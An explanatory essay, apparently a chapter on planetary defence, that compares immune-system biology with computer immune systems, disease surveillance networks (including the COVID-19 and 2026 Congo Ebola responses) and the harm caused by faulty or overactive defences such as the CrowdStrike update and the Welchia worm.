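Vertebrates face the same kind of race with every infection. Some bacteria can double in 20 minutes, while the body takes days to prepare its most precise defences against a germ it has never met. Animals usually survive because other defences act sooner and the slow ones can multiply too.

### Barriers and the fast response

Skin, mucus and stomach acid stop most germs before they get inside. These barriers work on known and unknown germs alike, so they are a form of passive protection. People with severe burns have lost part of this protection, and infection is one of the main causes of death among them.

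The innate immune system deals with germs that get past the body's outer barriers. Its cells have receptors, surface proteins that bind particular molecules. Each person inherits the whole set, which fits molecules that many microbes have and human cells normally lack, such as parts of bacterial cell walls. White blood cells called neutrophils usually start to arrive within hours and swallow bacteria. Cells infected with a virus release interferons, proteins that help neighbouring cells resist it. Interferons slow the virus before the body has identified it, which gives other defences more time to act.

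### The slow response

The adaptive immune system identifies particular germs. It relies on B cells, which make antibodies, and T cells, some of which kill infected cells while others recruit more immune cells. The body has far too few genes to encode a separate receptor for each possible germ, so each new T cell assembles its receptor at random from a stock of gene segments.

*Immune tolerance* (2025), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in medicine, lists the DNA segments that combine to encode human T cell receptors. One half of a typical receptor uses one of 54 V segments and one of 61 J segments. The other half uses one of about 67 V segments, one of two D segments and one of 14 J segments. That allows about 6 million combinations. Cells also add and remove random letters of DNA where the segments join, which raises the theoretical total above 10^15. A person has less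 than a thousandth as many T cells, so each receptor has to bind a range of similar protein fragments.

T cells are so varied that some will fit a germ no human has ever met. The Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025) gives the virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The few cells that fit then multiply, a process the Australian immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet named clonal selection in 1957. A T cell that divides three times a day has about a thousand descendants after a little over three days.

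If a bacterium doubled every 20 minutes without limit, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. They would run out of food long before that, but T cells are still too few at first to control such fast growth, and depend on the innate response to hold the bacteria down while they multiply. Against a new germ, the adaptive response usually takes four to seven days to have much effect, and antibodies often take about two weeks to peak.

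Some of the matching T and B cells survive for years as memory cells. If a person has a hundred times as many matching cells at the second infection as at the first, the response starts almost seven doublings ahead, which saves about two days. Vaccines create this memory without the illness.

### How the body restrains its own defence

Random assembly also produces receptors that fit the body's own tissues. T cells mature in the thymus, a small organ behind the breastbone, where other cells show them fragments of the body's own proteins. T cells that bind strongly to these fragments die. A gene called AIRE lets the thymus make proteins that otherwise appear only in particular organs, such as insulin from the pancreas. This allows the thymus to test each new T cell against a sample of proteins from across the body before releasing it, although some dangerous cells escape.

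A T cell that has left the thymus needs two signals before it responds for the first time. Its receptor must fit a protein fragment on another cell, and that cell must also display a second protein, which it usually does after detecting signs of infection. In 1987 Marc Jenkins and Ronald Schwartz found that T cells that received only the first signal became unresponsive, so recognizing a target without signs of infection can make the body tolerate it. A similar rule would reduce a shield's false alarms, but an enemy could hide by suppressing either signal.

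The 2025 Nobel Prize was for the discovery of another safeguard, regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. Japanese researchers had found in 1969 that mice developed autoimmune diseases if surgeons removed their thymus three days after birth. Shimon Sakaguchi showed that T cells from healthy mice could prevent this, and in 1995 his team identified the protective cells by a surface protein called CD25. When the team gave T cells without CD25 to mice that lacked a thymus, the mice developed inflamed thyroids, stomachs and joints. Giving them T cells with CD25 soon afterwards protected them.

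Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell studied a strain of mice whose males died within weeks as T cells destroyed their organs. They narrowed the cause to a stretch of DNA with about 20 genes, checked them one by one and found the mutation, two extra DNA letters, in the last. Adding a working copy of the gene, Foxp3, saved the mice. Mutations in the human version cause a similar disease in boys, which is fatal without a stem cell transplant. In 2003 Sakaguchi's team showed that the gene controls the development of regulatory T cells.

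A defence with random detectors must therefore restrain them while it operates, as well as screen them beforehand. The discovery also showed that a fault in one gene is enough to make the human immune system attack the body, even though the system has more than a trillion cells. Distributing a shield among many machines would not help much if they all relied on the same component to restrain them.

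### Foreignness or danger

In 1994 Polly Matzinger, an immunologist at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed that the immune system responds to danger rather than to whatever is foreign. Immunologists had long thought its basic task was to tell self from non-self, but the body tolerates food, trillions of gut bacteria and, in pregnancy, a fetus with half its genes from someone else. In her model, damaged cells release alarm molecules, which prompt nearby cells to give T cells the second signal. Something foreign but harmless causes no alarm, so the immune system doesn't attack it.

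The evidence supports parts of both views. Injured cells release molecules that provoke an immune response, including uric acid. Researchers have also found the receptors that Matzinger's rival Charles Janeway predicted in 1989, which detect microbial molecules, so foreignness can trigger the second signal too. The danger model does not easily explain transplant rejection. Surgery damages tissue, which could account for early rejection, but patients who stop taking immunosuppressive drugs can reject a kidney years after the wound has healed.

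The two models lead to different shields. A shield that attacks whatever is foreign needs an accurate description of everything legitimate, which keeps changing as people invent new software, organisms and machines. A shield that responds to damage doesn't need that description, but it can't act until some damage has occurred. In Kurzweil's two-stage attack, serious damage begins only after the replicators have spread everywhere, so this shield would respond far too late. Uncontrolled copying might be a better signal, because a replicator can't spread without it.

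### No cell in command

No cell directs the immune response. A cell infected by a virus displays fragments of the proteins it is making, including the virus's. An activated killer T cell with a matching receptor destroys the infected cell on contact. Cells coordinate mainly through chemical signals that are strongest near the infection. Detection, decision and action therefore happen close together, and losing any one cell has little effect.

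This arrangement delays the response, because the few matching T cells have to find the infection. They circulate through the lymph nodes, where other cells bring fragments of germs from the surrounding tissue, and the first match can take a day or more.

*Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) lists features of the immune system that computer security could copy, including diversity, disposable parts, imperfect detection and having no component that the rest must trust. The last is only partly true of the body. Every T cell passes through the thymus, which largely determines what it will tolerate, and the immune system relies on regulatory T cells throughout life. A multipolar shield could similarly screen detectors against shared standards and leave each response to local owners, but a mistake in the standards would affect everyone.

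### Copying the thymus

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a method of detecting computer viruses modeled on the deletion of T cells in the thymus. The negative selection algorithm splits a protected file into short strings of equal length, then generates random strings as candidate detectors. It discards every candidate that matches a protected string and keeps the rest as detectors. If a detector later matches any part of the file, the file has changed.

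Two random strings very rarely match exactly, so the algorithm accepts partial matches, in which the strings agree in enough consecutive positions. If the rule requires eight in a row, two random 32-bit strings match about 5% of the time.

The cost depends on three numbers. P_m is the probability that two random strings match, S is the number of protected strings, and P_f is the chance of missing a change that the user will accept. A set of N detectors misses a random foreign string with probability (1 − P_m)^N, or roughly e^(−N × P_m). Setting this equal to P_f gives

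N = −ln(P_f) / P_m

A candidate becomes a detector only if it matches none of the S protected strings, which happens with probability (1 − P_m)^S. The number of candidates needed is therefore

N / (1 − P_m)^S

Suppose the user accepts a 10% chance of missing a change, and P_m is 0.02. The algorithm then needs about 115 detectors however large the file is. But if the file has 256 strings, only about one candidate in 176 survives, so the algorithm must generate about 20,000 candidates. For 512 strings, which at 32 bits each is only two kilobytes, it must generate 3.6 million. The number doubles with every 34 extra strings.

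Forrest and colleagues noted that choosing a matching rule with P_m close to 1/S minimizes the number of candidates. The table compares this with keeping P_m at 0.02, again for a 10% chance of missing a change.

| Protected strings | Candidates if P_m stays at 0.02 | Candidates if P_m is 1/S |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,500 | 800 |
| 256 | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| 512 | 3.6 million | 3,200 |
| 1,024 | 111 billion | 6,400 |

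The savings are very large, but each detector then covers less, so the algorithm needs more of them, about 1,180 instead of 115 for 512 strings. The user also has to change the matching rule as the file grows.

In tests, 46 detectors guarding 128 random strings missed about 16% of single random changes, somewhat more than the 9% the theory predicted. Real viruses were easier to catch because they make many changes at once. Ten detectors found the Timid virus, which adds about 300 bytes to a program, in all 100 trials. But 50 detectors missed a change to a single instruction 62% of the time.

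Forrest and colleagues expected many sites with different detectors to make up for this weakness. If five sites each miss a change 62% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five miss it only about 9% of the time. That protects the network if a site that notices the change can warn the others, but it may not save the first site attacked.

Some changes escape every detector. Suppose the protected strings are 110 and 011, and two strings match if they agree in two neighbouring positions. The foreign string 111 is then undetectable, because any detector that matched its first two digits would also match 110, any detector that matched its last two would also match 011, and the algorithm would have discarded both. Forrest and colleagues recognized that an attacker could build a virus from pieces of the protected file, and suggested cutting the file into different lengths at each site.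 People have a comparable defence, because the molecules that display protein fragments to T cells vary from person to person. A virus whose fragments are not displayed in one body may have them displayed in another.

The algorithm also needs a clean file to start from and works best on data that rarely change. A shield for civilization would have neither advantage, since nobody has a complete record of legitimate activity, and any record would soon be out of date. Forrest and colleagues also modelled only deletion in the thymus, a year before Sakaguchi identified regulatory T cells by CD25, so their system had nothing to restrain a detector that escaped deletion and reacted to legitimate data.

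Later researchers found faster ways to generate detectors, but some who applied the method to network traffic still found that it required too much computation. Forrest's group moved from checking files to monitoring how programs behave. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji credits the 1994 paper with inspiring much research, but also considers it important for showing how much work remains. Mainstream antivirus products took a different approach.

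### IBM's digital immune system

David Chess, a researcher at IBM, suggested in 1991 that computers should detect new viruses automatically and share the results. Kephart's *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* developed the idea and proposed a defence that would replicate itself, spreading from machine to machine as the virus had. *An immune system for cyberspace* (Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer, 1997) described a working system that could identify an unknown virus and deliver a cure within minutes.

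Each computer stored a short fingerprint of every program. If a program changed, the software tried to reconstruct the original from the new version. Most viruses keep the original program intact so that the user will not notice anything wrong, but the original usually cannot be reconstructed after an ordinary update. A successful reconstruction was therefore strong evidence of infection.

The computer then sent a sample to IBM's laboratory, where machines ran it among decoy programs until it infected some of them. The system compared infected and clean decoys to find the parts of the virus that stayed the same. From these it chose as the signature the sequence of 16 to 24 bytes least likely to appear in ordinary software, judging by about 20,000 clean programs. This screening served the same purpose as screening in the thymus. The infected decoys were closer to Matzinger's alarm signals,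 because they showed what the virus did and not just that it was unfamiliar.

IBM reported that most file viruses took less than two minutes to analyse. The system was weaker against viruses in the small programs embedded in documents, initially detecting only about 65% of them.

IBM gave up the idea of spreading the cure directly between neighbouring machines and moved to a central laboratory, which was easier to secure and keep up to date but gave attackers a single target (Bussa, *The Future of Fighting Viruses*). The antivirus company Symantec licensed the technology and planned to combine it with its own software and Intel's management tools (Bekker 1999, *Symantec Releases Digital Immune System*). The technology went on sale as part of Norton AntiVirus in 2000. Bussa thought the system might fail against an entirely new type of virus, and pointed out that removing a virus would not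 restore files it had destroyed.

Speed remained a problem. A two-minute analysis would have given the Slammer worm time to double 14 times, even if a cure could then have reached every computer instantly. Slammer also stayed in memory and did not infect files, so the decoy programs would not have caught it. *Blended malware defence* (2008), an article in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin by a former member of IBM's project, reported that malware could still spread much faster than defenders could collect samples, analyse them and distribute updates. False alarms were also holding back products that tried to recognize threats in advance.

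Automated analysis and rapid updates have since become ordinary parts of antivirus software. IBM's system reached customers by departing from the body's design. It relied on one laboratory to do the difficult analysis and send out the results.

### One Earth and many bodies

Individual immune systems often fail, but the species usually survives. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control wild rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Survivors passed on their resistance. Over seven epidemics in one district, the death rate from a standard strain fell from about 90% to about 25%. The population's defences improved because most of the vulnerable animals died, and a shield for the whole Earth could not improve in this way.

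Separate shields would resemble separate animals only if one could fail without causing the others to fail. Even then, survival would not be certain. A fungus that infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians has contributed to the decline of about 500 species and the probable extinction of about 90, according to a 2019 estimate by Scheele and colleagues. Those animals had innate and adaptive immune systems but had not adapted to the fungus.

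People are also vulnerable to new germs. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, including many healthy young adults. A few T cells that fit a new virus let the body begin to respond, but the virus may do fatal damage before those cells multiply.

The successes that Drexler cited as evidence for shields came after roughly 500 million years of evolution, in which animals whose defences failed left fewer descendants. Drexler's contests between simulated threats and shields might speed up some of this trial and error, but engineers could test only against attacks that someone had thought of. Evolution also limits how deadly many natural germs become, because a germ that kills its victims before it can spread tends to die out, but the designer of a weapon could ignore that limit.

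One great advantage of designed defences is that they can share what they learn. Someone who recovers from measles cannot pass the immunity to a neighbour, although a mother gives her baby some antibodies. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit (1991), in *Immune Machines*, imagined medical nanomachines that carried descriptions of every germ known to medicine. They wrongly claimed that the body can respond only to organisms it has met before, but they were right that it remembers only its own encounters. IBM expected to send a cure to a thousand computers in less than half an hour, once its laboratory had analysed a single sample.

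Sharing one answer also gives every machine the same blind spot, and a mistaken answer spreads as quickly as a correct one. IBM's team suggested that different computers might eventually use different signatures for the same virus. An attacker who altered the virus to avoid one signature would still have to avoid the others.

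## How well disease surveillance networks work

Health agencies already run something close to the detection half of a planetary shield. Biosurveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of data to detect disease outbreaks, draws on flu clinics, doctors' emails, sewage, and nose swabs from airline passengers. Unlike IBM's antivirus system, which could find a computer virus and produce a cure by itself, disease surveillance can only warn people, who then have to believe the warning and act on it.

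### How a signal travels

The oldest global surveillance network is the World Health Organization (WHO) influenza network, which dates from 1952. Clinics swab some patients who have flu-like illness, and national centres in more than 120 countries test the swabs. The centres send samples to a few reference laboratories, which compare the viruses with the strains in current vaccines. The network can also detect new flu viruses. In April 2009, tests on two children in California showed influenza A but matched none of the usual human strains, and a reference laboratory identified the virus that caused that year's pandemic. The same tests would have been negative if the children had caught something other than flu.

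A doctor can report strange cases before any laboratory has identified the disease. ProMED, an email service founded in 1994, collects reports from doctors, newspapers and readers. Specialist moderators check them, add comments and send them to subscribers. The service is cheap and doesn't depend on a laboratory test, but somebody has to notice that the patients are unusual. It is also fragile. Many of its moderators stopped work in 2023 in a dispute over pay.

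Sewage testing can detect infections even if nobody sees a doctor, because many infected people shed virus in their faeces. One sample from a treatment plant covers everyone upstream. Most programmes use PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to measure. In 2013 Israeli laboratories that knew to look for polio found it in the sewage of the town of Rahat, and health workers gave children an existing vaccine before any had been paralysed.

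Since 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has asked passengers arriving at airports for anonymous nose swabs, which laboratories test in batches. Renee Wegrzyn and colleagues found that the programme detected one new form of the Omicron variant seven days earlier than any other US report, and another 43 days earlier. Rare infections are harder to detect. If one passenger in 1,000 is infected, 500 swabs have a 39% chance of including one from an infected person, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 swabs.

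### Reading everything in the sewer

PCR can find only a virus whose genome is already known, as Child, Airey, Maloney and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*. Untargeted sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an early-warning project now called SecureBio Detection, was set up to develop this method.

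At a treatment plant, an automatic sampler collects small amounts of incoming sewage over 24 hours. Technicians concentrate the viruses, extract the genetic material and convert any RNA into DNA. A machine reads millions or billions of short fragments without targeting particular organisms, and software compares each one with libraries of known genomes. According to *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity*, most of the material comes from bacteria, and most of the viruses infect bacteria. The software keeps the few fragments that match viruses able to infect people. To find an unknown virus, it can look for fragments that resemble a known viral family, or for any sequence that becomes steadily more common from week to week, as a spreading virus's would.

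Metagenomic sequencing of wastewater has to read a very large number of genetic fragments to detect human viruses, because they are so scarce in sewage. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues compared sewage data from four studies with local infection rates. Viruses that infect people made up about 2.5 to 18 of every million fragments.

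Let a be the share of fragments that come from a new virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it. Let K be the number of viral fragments needed to raise an alarm, and c the percentage of people infected so far. The number of fragments to read each week is then roughly

n = K / (a × c)

For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, the most favourable study implied that a was 2.4 × 10^-7. If 100 viral fragments are needed to trigger an alarm, a laboratory has to read about 420 million fragments a week to detect the virus by the time 1% of people have caught it. Detecting it at 0.01% takes a hundred times as many.

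Grimm and colleagues turned these numbers into yearly costs for one site, including laboratory processing and sequencing. The ranges show how much the estimated cost depended on which study's sewage and laboratory methods they assumed.

| Method and type of virus | Cost to detect at 1% infected | Cost to detect at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, norovirus-like | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
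| Untargeted, SARS-CoV-2-like | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Respiratory panel, SARS-CoV-2-like | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

The panel in the last row is a set of probes that pull genetic material from about 40 known respiratory viruses out of the sample before sequencing. It makes early detection of those viruses cheap but may make unexpected ones harder to detect. Memory cells give the body a similar advantage against germs it has already encountered.

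By the response-window formula, detection at 0.01% instead of 1% gains about 6.6 doublings, or 20 days if cases double every three days. At the lowest estimate for untargeted detection, this earlier warning costs an extra $1.8 million a year per site. If the laboratory takes a week to process each sample, the gain falls to 13 days.

These costs are rough because they rest on three American studies and a virus that researchers already knew was there. They also apply to a single city. In a city of a million people, 0.01% is 100 infections, but if the virus came from abroad, thousands of people elsewhere may already have it. Nose swabs contain much less irrelevant material than sewage, and sequencing pooled swabs was about twice as sensitive in simulations of a COVID-like virus. Early in an outbreak, though, a batch of swabs may not include anyone who is infected.

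### COVID-19, from first cases to global alert

Genetic comparisons suggest that SARS-CoV-2 began spreading among people in Wuhan around mid-November 2019. The earliest identified patients fell ill in December. By 27 December a commercial laboratory had sequenced material from one patient's lungs and found a new coronavirus, and a Wuhan doctor had alerted local officials. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice, which leaked, and ProMED reported it that night.

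The WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020. Two days later, China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish results without permission. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 11 January, and officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

Untargeted sequencing therefore found the virus within a few days of being used on a patient. The outside world learned of the virus about six weeks after it began to spread, and the formal alarm came a month later. In a month, an unchecked epidemic grows about 30-fold if it doubles every six days and a thousandfold if it doubles every three. Most governments then waited even longer to act. The independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO called February 2020 a lost month.

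### Ebola in Congo, 2026

The first sign of the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo came on 30 April, according to *2026 Ebola epidemic*. On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-east, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). A provincial laboratory ran the standard Ebola test on 20 samples from a neighbouring district, and all were negative. The national laboratory in Kinshasa then found Ebola in eight samples, and by 15 May sequencing had identified the Bundibugyo species, which the standard test does not detect. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

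The WHO declared an international emergency the next day, far sooner after the first alert than it had with COVID-19. But the virus had already been spreading undetected for a long time. In May, the earliest known patient was a health worker who had fallen ill on 24 April. In August, the WHO said that genetic sequencing put the start of the outbreak in February, and that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*). The exact date is still in dispute, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026).

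Confirmed Ebola cases in the Democratic Republic of Congo rose from about 4,200 in early August to more than 12,000 in late November. This growth was slow compared with COVID-19, but the response still could not catch up. Only 15% of new cases were already known contacts of a patient, according to Reuters' *Congo's Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February* (2026) reported that 60 to 70% of deaths in August occurred outside treatment centres, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) put the share at 63% for the three weeks to 17 November.

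Two other outbreaks help explain why this one grew so large. In September 2025 Congo had declared an outbreak of the common Ebola species, for which a test and a licensed vaccine exist, and ended it within three months, after 64 cases. Uganda faced the same Bundibugyo virus in 2026, also without a vaccine. It confirmed its first imported case four days after the patient entered hospital, and its outbreak ended in July after 20 cases, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). Eastern Congo had armed conflict, strikes by unpaid health workers and an epidemic that had already spread undetected for months. These comparisons don't show how much each factor contributed, but Uganda's success suggests that the lack of a vaccine was not decisive.

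### Seven days, one day, seven days

Public health agencies increasingly measure their speed against the 7-1-7 target. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection*, a study of Cambodia, defines it as detecting a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notifying the responsible authority within one day, and completing seven early response actions, such as an initial investigation, within another seven days. More than 90 countries were using or trying it by 2025, according to Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge*. Earlier measures mostly recorded whether a country had a laboratory rather than how quickly the country used it.

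*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* found that, among events in Thailand with enough data in 2024 and early 2025, 85% met the detection target, 73% the notification target and 83% the response target. Only 50% met all three, about what we would expect if the three steps were independent (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 = 0.52). *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* found that 24% of 42 events in 2021 and 2022 met all three. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* reports that Liberia detected 97 of 134 events in time, and that the slowest detection took 69 days. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) found that only 39% of outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases met the response target.

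The figures probably make health systems look faster than they are, because an outbreak that nobody notices never enters the data. The recorded date of emergence can also be wrong. Based on what officials knew in May 2026, Congo detected its Ebola outbreak in six days and met the target, but if the virus had been spreading since February, detection took at least two months.

A country that meets all three 7-1-7 targets can still take 15 days to detect an outbreak, report it and complete an early response. In that time, infections that double every three days grow 32-fold, so the targets suit Ebola much better than a fast-spreading respiratory virus.

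### Software that sorts the alarms

The hardest part of detection is often deciding which reports matter. According to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, South Sudan's health system received 414,057 alerts after the country adopted the target in August 2023. Staff verified 7% of them, and nine turned out to be outbreaks, or about one for every 46,000 alerts received.

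Automated disease surveillance has had mixed results. HealthMap, a system at Boston Children's Hospital, scans news and social media for signs of disease. It sent an alert about the Wuhan pneumonia on 30 December 2019, about half an hour before ProMED did, the Associated Press later reported. But the system rated the seriousness as three out of five, and HealthMap's researchers took days to recognize the alert's importance. ProMED's later message came from an epidemiologist who was already alarmed and explained why.

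Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from people's searches, did worse. David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks they examined. Search habits had changed, partly because Google had changed its search engine.

Neither test is much evidence of how well current AI would sort alerts, since it can read a report far better than those systems could. There would still be a trade-off between reducing the number of alerts to check and missing real outbreaks. If a program discarded 90% of South Sudan's alerts and 10% of the real outbreaks, staff would have about 41,000 alerts left to check and could expect to miss about one of the nine outbreaks.

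### Vaccines in a hundred days

Detecting a new disease is of little use without a response, which usually has to be developed from scratch. Scientists published the SARS-CoV-2 genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, a record. In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to make safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days after a pandemic threat is recognized.

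Five years on, the mission is well short of its goal. Its secretariat, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), warned in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) that readiness was becoming increasingly fragile. Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* reports that the goal is out of reach in many regions. The *IPPS 2025 Implementation report Visual summary* (2026) lists unstable funding, uneven regulators and vaccine hesitancy among the barriers in 2025. The secretariat will operate only until March 2027, according to GloPID-R (2026).

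Bundibugyo was a fair test, because scientists had known about the virus since 2007. On 7 August, 84 days after Congo declared the outbreak, WHO advisers recommended a trial of the existing Ebola vaccine, which targets the more common species. Day 100 was 23 August, and vaccination with an experimental vaccine reportedly began on 30 November, day 199. About two-thirds of the cases confirmed by then came after 7 August, so a vaccine ready on time could have reached many people before they were infected.

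Health workers were using ring vaccination, which means vaccinating a patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. If only 15% of new cases came from known contacts, this approach might have missed most chains of infection.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped found the Nucleic Acid Observatory, doubts that vaccines can be the main defence against a fast pandemic. An unchecked infection that doubled every three days would reach everyone in the world in about 99 days, so even a vaccine that met the 100-day target would arrive too late. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), his paper, proposes delaying misuse by limiting access to the most dangerous knowledge and materials, detecting new pathogens through untargeted sequencing, and defending people with protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These defences are passive protection, so they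 can start as soon as a pathogen is detected.

Real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour, which gives vaccines more time than his argument allows. Protective equipment also has to reach people. Health teams in Congo reported shortages of it in August, three months after the alarm, although manufacturers have made it for decades.

### Why a country might keep quiet

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. The WHO may also follow up reports from other sources, such as ProMED, and ask the government to verify them. It cannot punish a government that stays silent.

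Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 created a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency, but not a milder one that could be raised earlier. The United States rejected the amendments, and in January 2026 it left the WHO. The WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

The member states also adopted a binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they can't open it for signature until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Rich countries want samples and genetic sequences quickly, and resist binding contracts for the companies that use them. Poorer countries fear handing over their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines, as Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* explains. Indonesia withheld bird flu samples in 2007 because companies could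 turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The negotiators missed a deadline in May 2026 and now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Until then, sharing depends largely on goodwill. If a government withheld the genome of a new virus, laboratories elsewhere could not design a PCR test for it until they had a case of their own to sequence.

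A government that reports early may lose trade and tourism. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days the United States, Britain and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for its skill in sequencing.

The WHO advises against travel bans on countries that report outbreaks, and argued in May 2026 that closing borders pushes people towards informal crossings where nobody checks them. But a single country can gain time from a ban. If a ban kept out 90% of infected travellers, it would delay the local epidemic by about 3.3 doublings, or ten days if cases double every three days. The country that reported the outbreak bears most of the cost. If the next government to find a new virus delays its report by ten days to avoid a ban, every other country loses as much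 time as the first ban gained. Compensation for lost trade would make early reporting less costly, but the amended International Health Regulations provide only for help with health systems.

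## When a shield attacks what it should protect

South Sudan's health system received about 46,000 alerts for every real outbreak, and the false ones wasted little more than staff time. An active shield would act on its alerts, so a false one could do real damage. Autoimmunity occurs when a defence attacks legitimate people, systems or activity because its definition of a threat is wrong or too broad. Bugs and faulty sensors can do the same damage even when the definition is sound.

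### A million false alarms for one real threat

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real threats that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Suppose a shield checks a billion actions a day, one of them hostile, with a specificity of 99.9%. It will wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless actions, or about a million a day. Even if it always catches the hostile one, only about one alarm in a million will be real. The same specificity would be excellent in a spam filter. If half of all email is junk, about 999 of every 1,000 messages that the filter flags will be junk.

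The owner can make the shield require stronger evidence before acting, but it will then miss more attacks. Suppose a very good detector gives each action a suspicion score. The scores of harmless actions form a bell curve, and those of hostile actions form another of the same width, centred five standard deviations higher.

| False alarms a day | Chance of catching the hostile action |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 97% |
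| 1,000 | 60% |
| 1 | 16% |

A threshold strict enough to allow only one false alarm a day would miss five attacks in six. To reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, the owner needs better evidence, which moves the two curves further apart.

American missile-warning crews have faced an even more extreme base rate. Between January 1979 and June 1980, according to The Harvard Crimson, they held 3,703 routine conferences about what their displays showed, another 148 because the displays seemed to indicate a possible attack, and five more to assess a threat. There was no attack. The false alarms did little harm because the first response was to confer, whereas a shield that fired whenever the displays suggested an attack would have fired about twice a week.

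### A faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent its Windows customers an update with new instructions for spotting suspicious behaviour, and their computers began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services.

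The cause was a counting error. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the instructions could refer to 21 pieces of information, while the software on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position. The new instructions required a particular value there, so the software tried to read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. The program that checked updates before release was also written to expect 21 pieces.

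CrowdStrike had a safer way to release software but did not use it for these instructions. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the main program went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid instructions skipped those steps so that defenders could keep up with attackers. This update was not urgent, since it was meant to collect data on possible new attack methods.

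CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But technicians had to repair many of the others by hand, and it took about ten days for 99% of the usual number of computers to be back online.

The insurance services firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft (Claims Journal, *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion*, 2024). Health care lost the most, about $1.94 billion, and airlines lost $860 million (Society of Actuaries, *CrowdStrike Disruption*). These are modelled estimates and may be far from the actual losses. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta alone claimed more than $500 million, over half of the airline total, though Delta was seeking damages at the time.

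### A cure that spread by itself

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster infected more than 100,000 Windows computers in a week, at first doubling about every nine minutes. A week after it appeared, someone released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. IBM researchers had once considered a cure that would spread this way, and Kurzweil wanted self-copying defenders against nanomachines.

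Welchia did more harm on some networks than Blaster, the worm it was meant to remove. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the US Navy's antivirus software had blocked Blaster but did not recognize Welchia, which slowed web services on 50,000 Navy computers almost to a standstill. OODA Loop reported that Welchia also got into Air Canada's network. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that if too many computers on one network downloaded the repair at once, the traffic could bring the network down. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver thought the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

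Welchia's author could not have tested it on all the networks it would reach, and had no way to recall it after releasing it. The author may have wanted to help, and probably did help some owners who would never have repaired their computers themselves. But a defender that copies itself grows exponentially, like the threat, so the harm from a small design mistake grows too.

### A false warning

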